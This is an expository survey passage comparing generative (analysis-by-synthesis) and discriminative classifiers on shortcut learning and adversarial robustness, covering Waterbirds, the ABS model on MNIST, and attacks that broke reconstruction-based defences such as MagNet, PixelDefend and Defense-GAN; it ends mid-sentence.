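# Do analysis-by-synthesis classifiers resist shortcut features better than discriminative ones?

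## What the two kinds of classifier learn, and what a shortcut is

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a species to a photograph or a diagnosis to a scan. A discriminative classifier learns the probability of each label given the input, so it needs only the features that distinguish the labels. A generative classifier learns what inputs with each label look like, then picks the label that best accounts for the input. Discriminative models have dominated image recognition since 2012, and they tend to rely on cues that work in the training data and fail elsewhere. Many researchers expected generative classifiers to do better because they have to account for the whole input, but the evidence gathered between 2018 and 2026 is mixed.

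### Birds and backgrounds

The Waterbirds dataset gives a simple example of the problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on other photographs, on these images. Its average test accuracy, weighted to match the training mix, was 97.3%. Its accuracy was only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, where random guessing would get 50%.

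The bird is the core feature, the property that defines the label and keeps predicting it when conditions change. The background is a shortcut, or spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Each pairing of a label with a value of the shortcut forms a group, and worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A low value can mean that the model relies on the shortcut, but it could also mean that the model had too few examples of a rare group. In a second run on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, and the network averaged 93.8% but got 6.7% on its worst group. A score that far below chance suggests that the network was using the background as evidence for the wrong bird. With full training it labelled all the training images correctly, including the 56 exceptions,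 but still did badly on new images like those exceptions.

A distribution shift is a change between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Data from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution, and all other data are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In subpopulation shift, the groups stay the same but their proportions change, as when waterbirds appear on land more often. In domain shift, the data come from a new source, such as a hospital whose tissue slides were not in the training set. A model has effective robustness if its OOD accuracy is higher than that of other models with the same in-distribution accuracy. This comparison is meant to separate resistance to the shift from a general improvement in accuracy.

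A test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data cannot expose a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the other two. The network could have solved the task using shape, position or the number of white pixels, and a test set with the same layout would not have shown which it used. When the researchers moved the objects, accuracy fell to random guessing, revealing that the network had learned position.

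*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified definition of a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it adds information about the label beyond the core feature in training but not in deployment. This precise definition excludes cases where the core feature fully determines the label. In Waterbirds, for example, the bird's species determines the label, so the background adds no information even in training, but networks use it anyway. The looser definition, a cue that predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere, covers both cases.

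*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the same scheme of groups beyond photographs, to AI agents that choose between a web search and a code interpreter. In training, a particular tag appeared with the factual questions that needed a search. When the researchers attached the tag to a mathematics problem, the agent searched the web.

### Two probabilities and one rule

Write x for the input and y for the label. A discriminative classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of the label given the input. A generative classifier estimates p(x|y), the probability of the input under each label, together with p(y), how common each label is. Bayes' rule connects them:

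p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x|y′) p(y′) over all labels y′.

The denominator p(x) is the same for every label, so a generative classifier can leave it out and choose the label with the largest p(x|y) p(y). If all labels are equally common, this is the label that makes the input most probable.

The difficulty lies in estimating p(x|y) when x is a photograph with hundreds of thousands of pixel values. Four families of model do it, each taking the label as an extra input or using a separate copy per label:

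- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the input to a short code, rebuilds it, and gives a lower bound on its log-likelihood.
- A normalizing flow passes the input through an invertible network and gives an exact likelihood.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from noised data, and the label under which it does so with the smallest error counts as the most probable.
- An autoregressive model predicts each part of the input from the parts before it, and the log-probabilities of the parts add up to log p(x|y).

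Classifying this way takes more computation than discriminative classification, because the model usually has to process the input once for every candidate label. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, also test a text classifier that needs less computation, called a pseudo-generative classifier. It learns to predict the text and then the label, and it classifies by predicting the label from the text. This model learns about the whole input, but it decides using p(y|x), as a discriminative model does.

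### Analysis by synthesis

*Vision as Bayesian inference* (Yuille and Kersten, 2006) traces the idea of recognising something by working out how it came about to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. The paper treats vision as inference from an image back to the objects that produced it. Since it is impossible to check every arrangement of objects, the paper proposes a search in two directions. Simple cues such as edges suggest candidates, and a generative model of each candidate then tests how well it accounts for the image. In one illustration, the edges suggest an E, an F or a set of parallel bars, and the F is chosen because it accounts for almost all the features of the image.

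Their main argument for modelling the entire image is "explaining away". A face detector may find a face in the bark of a tree. If the system also has a model of bark, that model accounts for the same patch better, so the system rejects the face. We would want a classifier to treat a misleading background the same way, but this depends on having separate models for the parts of a scene. A classifier with one model for "waterbird" and one for "landbird" has no separate model of water, so it can't explain the water away unless training happens to separate bird from background inside each model.

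Yuille and Kersten also stress that Bayesian inference does not require analysis by synthesis, and the quick cues in their system come from discriminative models. Later work on classifiers uses "analysis by synthesis" more loosely, for any method that labels an input by p(x|y) or by how well a model of each class can reconstruct it.

### How much data each kind needs

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001), the classic comparison of the two kinds, examines two simple classifiers that both draw a straight-line boundary, or its equivalent in many dimensions, and differ only in how they learn where to put it. Naive Bayes, the generative one, estimates how each feature is distributed within each class, treating the features as independent once the label is known. Logistic regression, the discriminative one, fits a weighted sum of the features directly to the labels.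 The paper does not address shortcuts. Most researchers at the time preferred discriminative methods, and the usual reason, given by the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, was that modelling p(x|y) means solving a more general problem on the way to an easier one.

Ng and Jordan proved that, with unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes. It converges to the best linear boundary, while naive Bayes converges to the one its independence assumption implies. But with n features, naive Bayes may need only on the order of log n training examples to reach its own limit, compared with n for logistic regression. The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each parameter separately, by counting or averaging. The chance that any one estimate is badly off shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, so a few more examples are enough to cover many more features. The proof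 also assumes that a fair share of the features carry information about the label. The predicted pattern mostly appeared on 15 datasets, with naive Bayes ahead on small training sets and logistic regression catching up or overtaking it as the sets grew.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the proof to more than two classes and found that naive Bayes also learned faster on features taken from large pretrained vision models. Results for modern text classifiers are less regular. Kasa and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, from scratch on nine datasets. One-layer models did not show the two regimes. At twelve layers, the generative models led when data were scarce, as the theory suggests, but with plentiful data a pseudo-generative model performed best, rather than the discriminative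 one. All these comparisons drew the training and test data from the same distribution, so they measure how fast the models learn, not whether they rely on shortcuts.

### Why a perfect generative model would take the shortcut too

If a generative classifier had p(x|y) and p(y) exactly right for the training distribution, Bayes' rule would give it the same p(y|x) as a perfect discriminative model. The two would agree on every input that the training distribution can produce, and they would rely on shortcuts to the same degree.

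Suppose, for example, that landbirds and waterbirds are equally common, and that a photograph is so blurred that the bird's shape is four times as probable for a landbird as for a waterbird. The background is water, which in the Waterbirds training data is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as probable for a waterbird as for a landbird. If background and shape are independent given the label, the two ratios multiply, and the odds are 19/4, or 4.75 to 1, in favour of "waterbird". That is a probability of 83%, which is correct for the training data. In a place where the background is unrelated to the type of bird, the bird is a landbird four times out of five, but both perfect models still answer "waterbird". If the photograph were sharp enough for the shape alone to identify the bird, the water would not change either model's answer.

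Any difference between the two kinds must therefore come from finite data, a model family that cannot represent the true distribution, or the course of training. Ng and Jordan's result depends on the first two. A wrong model family can easily hurt the generative classifier. For example, naive Bayes applied to raw pixels would count ten thousand blue pixels as ten thousand independent pieces of evidence for a waterbird, even though they amount to one piece repeated.

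The course of training probably matters most for neural networks, since they use shortcuts even when they don't need them. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies the sharp-photograph case in a linear model, with one stable feature that determines the label and a shortcut that does not. A classifier that used only the stable feature would be optimal. The paper proves that standard training still produces a model that depends more on the shortcut, and attributes this to gradient descent's tendency to find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that early training learns a spurious feature faster than the core feature if the spurious one is common and stronger. Li and colleagues argue that once the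 shortcut fits most of the examples, the loss on them flattens out and little signal remains to push a discriminative model towards the core feature.

Generative classifiers might learn more than the shortcut because they have to predict the whole input. A model that has learned to predict the water must still learn to predict the bird. One concern is that it must also predict details such as ripples, leaves and noise, which have no bearing on the label.

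### Shortcuts, attacks and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have also looked to generative classifiers for protection against deliberate attacks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it; in images, the change is often invisible to a person. Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy when every test input may be perturbed within a stated limit, such as a maximum change to any pixel. Without a mathematical proof, testers cannot be sure that no permitted perturbation would succeed, so they usually report accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. Because a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, credible tests use an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence.

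Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as partly a consequence of shortcut learning, since tiny changes to an input can alter patterns that predict the label in the dataset. They see a related failure in networks that confidently label an abstract pattern "guitar". The two failures may well be related, but a generative model would have to prevent each in a different way.

Inputs that test for a spurious correlation combine ordinary features in an unusual way. To classify them correctly, the ratio of p(x|y) between labels must favor the correct label even when the shortcut indicates the wrong one. Worst-group and OOD accuracy measure this. Adversarial perturbations are a harsher test because the ratio must favor the correct label even at the worst point near each input, which an adversary chooses.

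If a bird classifier receives a picture of a lorry, no label is correct, and the useful response is to flag the picture as unfamiliar. A discriminative classifier has no direct way to do this, because its probabilities must add up to one over the labels it was trained on. A generative classifier can compute p(x), the term that drops out of the decision rule, and treat a low value as a warning. But anything that is equally probable under all labels, such as a patch of plain sky, doesn't affect the comparison between labels but still counts in full towards p(x). A model can therefore be good at classifying and bad at detecting unfamiliar inputs, or the reverse.

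Success at one kind of robustness is thus weak evidence about another. Li and colleagues, who found that generative classifiers were more robust to distribution shifts, point to earlier work in which adversarial robustness did not carry over to such shifts. Robustness to random damage is another kind, and the discriminative model did better on it in tests by Kasa and colleagues. When they replaced words in the test texts at random, their twelve-layer autoregressive classifier lost 10% of its score once 28.9% of the words had changed, while the discriminative model lost that much at 32.2%. When they deleted words instead, the autoregressive classifier reached the same loss at 37.8% and the discriminative model at 51.1%.

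## One generative model per digit: the 2018 analysis-by-synthesis classifier

*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), a classifier designed to withstand adversarial attacks. ABS recognises a handwritten digit by finding which of ten generative models, one per digit, can best reproduce it. Schott and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel greyscale digits. Ordinary networks label about 99% of MNIST's test images correctly but are easy to attack.

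The strongest defence at the time was adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attack algorithm has perturbed. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* to reach more than 89% accuracy on MNIST against the strongest attacks they tried. These attacks could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Schott and colleagues doubted that the network had learned what makes a digit a digit, because it resisted only the kind of change it had trained on and labelled meaningless images as digits with high confidence. They reasoned that a classifier with a model of each class could check whether an input contained the features that class should have.

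### Ten autoencoders and a search

ABS has a separate VAE for each digit from 0 to 9, and each one trains only on images of its own digit. The encoder turns an image x into a distribution over codes z, each of eight numbers, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Training pushes up the VAE's lower bound on the log-likelihood:

log p(x|y) ≥ E[log p(x|z, y)] − KL(q(z|x, y) ‖ p(z))

E averages over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution q, so the first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image from those codes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It penalises the encoder when q differs from p(z), a bell curve centred on zero.

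The obvious way to classify a new image would be to run it through all ten encoders and compare the ten bounds. Schott and colleagues decided against this because an encoder is itself a feed-forward neural network, with the usual weakness. An attacker could perturb the image so that the encoder for the correct digit gave a bad code, and the decoder would then rebuild the image badly even though a good code existed. They therefore used the encoders only in training. At test time, ABS searches for the best code directly and gives each digit the score

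ℓ(x, y) = max over z of [ −‖G(z, y) − x‖² / 2σ² − KL(N(z, s) ‖ N(0, 1)) ] + constant

G(z, y) is the image that the decoder for digit y produces from code z, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean distance between two images. The constant σ sets how heavily reconstruction errors count, and N(z, s) is a bell curve of fixed width s around the code. For each digit, the search tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best of them with 50 steps of gradient descent. The random starts make the search less likely to settle on a code that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Classifying one image takes 80,000 trial codes and 500 gradient steps, while an ordinary network needs a single pass.

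ABS chooses the digit with the highest score. To turn the scores into probabilities it uses a modified form of Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = (exp(α ℓ(x, y)) + η) / Σ (exp(α ℓ(x, c)) + η), summed over all ten digits c

Without η, an image that all ten VAEs reconstruct very badly could still receive a confident label, because one VAE would reconstruct it slightly better than the rest. A small positive η moves the probabilities for such an image towards one in ten for every digit. Neither α nor η changes which digit gets the highest probability.

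A variant called Binary ABS rounds every pixel to black or white before it classifies the image, which loses little because most MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other. It also multiplies each digit's score by a factor between 0.96 and 1.06, chosen to improve accuracy on the training labels. These factors can change which digit the model predicts, so Binary ABS is a generative classifier with a slight discriminative correction.

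### A guarantee based on distance

A small change to the image can change the distances in the score only by a small amount, which allows a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the VAE for the correct digit can rebuild an image to within a distance r, and no other VAE can get closer than d. An attacker who moves the image by a distance ε can increase r by at most ε and reduce d by at most ε. Leaving aside the penalty on unusual codes, the label cannot change as long as r + ε is less than d − ε, which means

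ε < (d − r) / 2

The full bound, which accounts for the penalty, averaged 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS over the MNIST test set. An earlier guarantee, for an adversarially trained network that also reached 99% accuracy, averaged 0.48. These distances are small, since turning one pixel from black to white moves an image by 1.

The guarantee also assumes that the search found the closest image each wrong VAE can generate. If it missed a closer one, the true d is smaller and the bound is too large. Schott and colleagues considered this unlikely with codes of only eight numbers, and repeated runs from different random starts gave nearly the same average.

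### The attacks and the results

The guarantee gives a perturbation size below which no attack can work. Each successful attack gives an upper limit on the smallest perturbation that works. Schott and colleagues measured size in three ways. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the original and the perturbed image, the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. With an L2 budget of 1.5, an attacker can turn two pixels from black to white or shift all 784 pixels by about 0.05. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, an attacker can shift every pixel by 0.3, an L2 distance of 8.4.

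Most attacks use the gradient, which shows how the model's output responds to a change in each pixel. ABS has no simple gradient because its scores come from a search. Many earlier defences had hidden the gradient without removing the weakness. The researchers therefore added attacks that estimate the gradient numerically and attacks that reuse perturbations computed on another network. They also ran decision-based attacks, which need only the model's final label. They introduced one of these, the Pointwise Attack, which adds black and white specks until the label changes, then removes every speck it can without changing the label back.

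They built another new attack, Latent Descent, specifically for ABS. It finds the wrong digit whose VAE best accounts for the image, moves the image 1% of the way towards that VAE's reconstruction, and repeats until the label changes. For each image and model, they kept the smallest perturbation that any attack found. The table shows the resulting accuracies. It includes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image, and an ordinary network that rounds its input pixels as Binary ABS does.

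| Largest perturbation allowed | Plain network | Plain network with rounding | Nearest neighbour | Adversarially trained network | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| L2 of 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 53% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| L-infinity of 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 22% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| L0 of 12 pixels | 19% | 38% | 34% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

ABS was far ahead under L2 perturbations. The median perturbation needed to fool it was 2.3, compared with 1.4 for the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues and 1.1 for the plain network. Nearest neighbour, which uses no neural network, also beat the adversarially trained one, so some of the advantage of ABS may come simply from comparing images by distance.

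Under L-infinity perturbations of 0.3, ABS kept only 8% accuracy. Its score depends on Euclidean distance, and a perturbation of this kind can move an image several times further than the 2.3 that is usually enough to fool it. Binary ABS kept 77%, because a change of 0.3 cannot move a fully black or white pixel across the rounding threshold of 0.5. But rounding alone raised a plain network from 0% to 64%, so most of this resistance probably does not come from generative modelling. Binary ABS also had only half the L2 robustness of ABS, possibly because rounding can flip a grey pixel at the edge of a stroke from black to white after a tiny change.

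The comparison also depends on the perturbation limit. The adversarially trained network saw perturbations of up to 0.3 in training, and it fell behind Binary ABS at 0.35. Its median L-infinity perturbation was 0.34, compared with 0.44 for Binary ABS.

The choice of attacks mattered just as much. Under L2 perturbations, a decision-based method called the Boundary Attack cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 37%, while no other single attack brought it below 71%. Without that attack, the network would have seemed much more robust. Latent Descent, an attack designed for ABS, reduced its accuracy to 85%, but two general attacks each reduced it to 83%. An attack designed for a model should normally be the strongest, so this result suggested that a better one was possible.

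Schott and colleagues also found that the adversarial images that fooled the plain network were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, while those that fooled ABS often looked like something between two digits and might make a person hesitate too. In a separate test, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a model assigned at least 90% confidence to a particular digit. The plain and adversarially trained networks reached that confidence on images that no person could recognise, but ABS did not.

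### A better attack, and the trouble with better generative models

In *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) computed an approximate gradient through the search. Their attack lets the search finish, takes five steps back from the best code, and descends to it again. The short second descent is an ordinary chain of calculations, so the attacker can trace how a change to a pixel would alter the final code.

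Chen and colleagues trained their own version of ABS to tell 3s from 5s. With codes of eight numbers, their attack succeeded with an average L2 perturbation of 4.85, while a version of Latent Descent needed 6.16. Their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so these distances are not directly comparable to the earlier ones. The original evaluation probably overstated the robustness of ABS, but Chen and colleagues still found it comparable to that of adversarial training.

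They then made the codes longer, which allows a VAE to draw a wider range of images. The average perturbation needed fell from 4.85 to 4.14 with sixteen numbers and to 3.90 with thirty-two. The reconstructions suggested that longer codes made it easier for a VAE to draw the wrong digit. With eight numbers, the VAEs for 3s and 5s could not draw each other's digit convincingly, but with thirty-two they could, using codes from parts of the code space that Chen and colleagues call "holes". Trying to confine the search to codes typical of the training images did not noticeably improve robustness.

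ABS works because each VAE is bad at drawing the other nine digits. Each VAE is trained only on its own digit, so this weakness is a side effect of its short code, not something it was trained to have. A more powerful generative model could therefore describe each digit better and still be easier to fool, which complicates the case for generative classifiers.

### Images on which the models disagree

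Attacks on a single model usually rely on the assumption that a small perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoided this assumption by playing models off against each other. They started with random noise and adjusted it until one model saw, say, a 7 and no 3 while another saw a 3 and no 7. For models A and B, they raised the score

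min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

which is high only if both models are confident and disagree. At least one of them must be wrong, and people can then judge which.

The researchers did this for nine MNIST models, including ABS. They showed 720 of the resulting images and 100 ordinary test digits to 30 people, who rated how likely each digit was to be present. ABS predicted these ratings best. When two discriminative models disagreed, people usually could not recognise a digit in the image, although both models were confident. When a discriminative model disagreed with ABS, people could almost always recognise a digit, and it was the one ABS had predicted.

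Golan and colleagues checked several other explanations. ABS has a separate network for each digit, so they built a discriminative classifier with one network per digit, and it came no closer to human judgement. Training a discriminative network on additional non-digit images did not stop it from classifying meaningless patterns as digits. A classifier that used features from a network trained on photographs did not beat ABS either. These checks make it more likely that the generative approach itself was responsible.

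ABS still agreed with people's ratings much less closely than one person agreed with the average of the others. On the 100 ordinary digits, it predicted people's ratings less well than the discriminative models did. Its advantage came entirely from strange images, where one would expect a shortcut to fail. But these images were strange in every respect, unlike a photograph of a waterbird on land, in which only the background is unusual.

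### Changing the digit without changing the prediction

A classifier can also fail by keeping its prediction when the correct label changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for small perturbations that make a person see a different digit but don't change the model's prediction. They call the resulting images invariance adversarial examples.

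To make each altered image, the researchers took a test image and found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then altered the test image in that direction. Their L0 version grouped the differing pixels into clusters and changed only the clusters needed to make the new digit. The attack did not use the model it would later target. The researchers asked 40 people to label the altered images, and counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The L0 version succeeded on 55 of 100 images, changing about 26 pixels on average. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the automatic attack succeeded on 21 of 100 images, and under a limit of 0.4 on 37. When one of the researchers edited 50 images by hand within the 0.4 limit, the label changed for 88% of them.

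The next table shows how often each model gave the new label that people gave, on the images where the automatic attack had succeeded.

| Perturbation | Plain network | Adversarially trained network (L-infinity) | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 80% | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| L-infinity of 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| L-infinity of 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 18% | 8% |

The plain network, which almost any ordinary attack can fool, agreed with people most often in all three tests, though the samples are small, especially the 21 images in the middle row. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against perturbations of increasing maximum size, and the networks trained with a higher maximum agreed with people less often.

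Binary ABS shows that a robustness score can be misleading. Under ordinary attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.4, it keeps 60% accuracy, compared with 7% for the adversarially trained network. But this accuracy is measured against the original label even when the attack has changed the digit, and a limit of 0.4 is often enough to change it. On images where the digit had changed, Binary ABS gave the new digit only 8% of the time.

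The paper attributes excessive invariance to reliance on features that are hard to disturb and that predict the label in the dataset without defining it. One example is the number of bright pixels, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST, even after changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. An 8 drawn with a thin pen is still an 8, so the number of bright pixels is a shortcut by the definition used for the Waterbirds backgrounds. A model could therefore score well on adversarial robustness by relying on a shortcut that is hard for an attacker to alter.

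Tramèr and colleagues did not test whether ABS uses the number of bright pixels. The ABS scoring rule suggests another possible cause. It sums the reconstruction error over all 784 pixels equally, so the few pixels that turn a 3 into a 5 count no more than any others. If the VAE for 3s reconstructs the rest of the image well enough, ABS can still label the image a 3. A classifier that has to account for the whole input can therefore give too little weight to the part that determines the label.

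### What handwritten digits can show

MNIST was a reasonable place to start because robustness was still unsolved there. ABS, a deep generative classifier, matched the accuracy of ordinary networks on it while resisting some attacks much better. Tramèr and colleagues chose the dataset because it was the only one on which anyone had achieved strong robustness.

MNIST's images are also unusually well suited to reconstruction-based methods. The digits are centred on a plain background, and nearly all the variation between images comes from the digits. A VAE that learns to draw the whole image therefore learns mostly about the core feature. In a photograph of a bird, by contrast, most pixels may belong to the background. The pixel distance between two images is also a better guide to meaning in MNIST than in photographs. In Golan and colleagues' tests, the second-best model of human judgement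 was a Gaussian kernel density estimator, which scores an image by its pixel distance to stored examples of each digit. When they repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and horses, the same method came last.

These MNIST experiments measured resistance to deliberate perturbations and agreement with people on synthetic images. None added a shortcut to the training data and reversed it in the test data, as Waterbirds does, so they provide no worst-group accuracy and little direct evidence about spurious correlations.

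On CIFAR-10, a preliminary version of ABS reached only 54% accuracy without any attack. This has to do with how little of a photograph's likelihood depends on its label. The adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy on the same dataset under attack. Golan and colleagues therefore replaced ABS in their CIFAR-10 experiment with a hybrid, the Joint Energy Model, which trains one network both to classify images and to assign high likelihood to realistic ones. The hybrid predicted people's judgements best overall, but on the controversial images alone its lead over adversarially trained networks was not statistically significant. On ordinary photographs, a purely discriminative network did best.

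An Ju and David Wagner extended the original design in *E-ABS* (2020). On photographs of house numbers and on traffic signs, they reported better robustness than ABS and adversarial training. These images are harder than MNIST, but a digit or sign still fills much of the picture, which makes them easier for a classifier that relies on reconstruction than a photograph of a bird in a landscape would be.

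## Defences that check an input by reconstructing it, and the attacks that broke them

ABS needs ten generative models and a long search for every image. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups tried to get similar protection with less computation. Some put a generative model in front of an ordinary classifier to clean up its inputs, some built faster generative classifiers, and some used reconstruction to check a classifier's answer. The first results were mostly strong, but attacks tailored to each defence later undid much of this success, usually through a part of the system that the generative model did not protect.

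### The off-manifold premise

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static. The few that look like digits or animals are often pictured as a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. These defences assume that adversarial examples lie off this surface. If so, a generative model trained only on normal images could reject an adversarial example, or move it back to the surface, without knowledge of the attack. Adversarial training, by contrast, requires generating attacks to train on.

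Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested the premise on CIFAR-10 with PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that gives an exact likelihood. They perturbed test images by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, using several attacks, and the log-likelihoods fell systematically. To turn this into a test for a single image, they ranked its likelihood among those of the N training images:

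p-value = (number of training images with no higher likelihood + 1) / (N + 1)

An image less probable than almost every training image gets a p-value near zero.

In the same experiments, random noise as large as the adversarial perturbations also made images improbable, yet an ordinary network still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92% of the clean ones. Low likelihood alone therefore does not explain why a classifier fails. The attacks also targeted only the classifier and did not try to keep the likelihood high. The adversarial examples they produced were improbable, but the defence needs this to be true of every adversarial example an attacker could find.

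### Repairing the image before classifying it

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders, simpler relatives of the VAE, to reject images far from the manifold, such as one with no digit in it, and to move back images that are slightly off it. One detector rejects an image that differs too much from its reconstruction. Another compares the classifier's outputs on the image and on its reconstruction, which should be similar for a normal image. If an image passes, the classifier receives a reconstruction of it instead of the original.

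On MNIST, MagNet kept more than 99% accuracy against nine of the ten attacks Meng and Chen tried. In these tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. Meng and Chen conceded that MagNet failed against a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the system. They proposed training several autoencoders and picking one at random at test time. Against the strongest attack, this raised accuracy from 0% to 80% when the attacker did not know the defence's parameters.

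Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, refuted even this limited claim. They trained their own autoencoders and made images that fooled them. The same images fooled MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 perturbation was only 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for attacks on an unprotected network. Different autoencoders trained for the same task evidently share many weaknesses, so keeping the parameters secret helped little.

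Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a similar defence, with a standard attack on the repair network and classifier together. The repair network enlarged the perturbations it was supposed to remove, increasing the images' average distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8. Schott and colleagues kept encoders out of ABS at test time to avoid this danger.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN seemed to avoid the problem by using slower procedures. PixelDefend works through the image one colour value at a time, replacing each with the value that PixelCNN rates most probable within 16 brightness levels of it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) compares it to a version of MagNet in which a single model is both detector and repairer. Under the strongest attack Song and colleagues tried, with perturbations of up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10, PixelDefend raised an ordinary network's accuracy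 from 0% to 46%. Accuracy reached 70% when they combined PixelDefend with a form of adversarial training, compared with 32% for the best other defence in their comparison.

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to turn random codes into images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. For an input x, Defense-GAN searches for the code z that minimises

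‖G(z) − x‖²

where G(z) is the generator's image, and passes that image to an ordinary classifier. The search resembles the one in ABS, but Defense-GAN has one generator for all the digits, so the search itself does not provide a label. On MNIST, four different classifiers kept between 92% and 99% accuracy under white-box attacks. One result hinted at a limit to the method. When the search ran for too many steps, accuracy under attack fell, because the generator began to reproduce some of the adversarial noise along with the digit.

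Both teams thought the whole system would be difficult to attack, because an attacker would have to trace the gradient back through the entire repair procedure. When Song and colleagues tried this, the gradient vanished, and none of the 100 images they produced in ten hours of computation fooled PixelDefend. They also argued that it would be hard to fool both the generative model and the classifier with the same change, because the two were trained separately. They promised to release their code and said they looked forward to attacks on it.

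### Hidden gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the term "obfuscated gradients" for the way some defences hide the gradient without removing the weakness. PixelDefend's output closely resembles its input, so even a crude approximation of the repair step gave them a usable gradient. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network protected by PixelDefend from the claimed 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to a classifier with stronger adversarial training did not improve on the 47% accuracy the classifier alone kept under attack.

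An attack on Defense-GAN searched the generator's own outputs for adversarial examples and found them every time. The average L2 perturbation was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an unprotected network. Because these images lie exactly on the generator's manifold, a perfect search for the closest generator output would return them unchanged. The classifier would still get them wrong, even though projection can ensure that its input looks like a digit.

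But the real search is imperfect, and it altered these images enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using an approximate gradient, reduced accuracy to 55% with perturbations of up to about 4. Defense-GAN therefore kept part of its claimed robustness, but apparently because its search was inaccurate. A better search would bring it closer to the idealised version that Athalye and colleagues had broken completely.

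In the original tests of Defense-GAN, every classifier kept more than 91% accuracy on MNIST against an attack with no limit on the size of its perturbations. An attacker with no limit can replace a 3 with a 7, so a result like this shows that the attack is not working properly. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) adds that an attacker can use a generative model to create an adversarial image from scratch, which leaves defences of this kind no explicit perturbation to remove. Researchers later tried repairing images again, this time with diffusion models.

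### Deep Bayes and its three detection rules

If the weak point is an ordinary classifier behind the generative model, the generative model can do the classifying instead. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) did this in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* with "deep Bayes" classifiers, which are built from VAEs. Unlike ABS, these classifiers use the encoder at test time to draw ten random codes for each label, so they don't need a long search.

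The researchers compared several ways of relating the image x, the label y and the code z. Their most robust version assumes that

p(x, z, y) = p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z)

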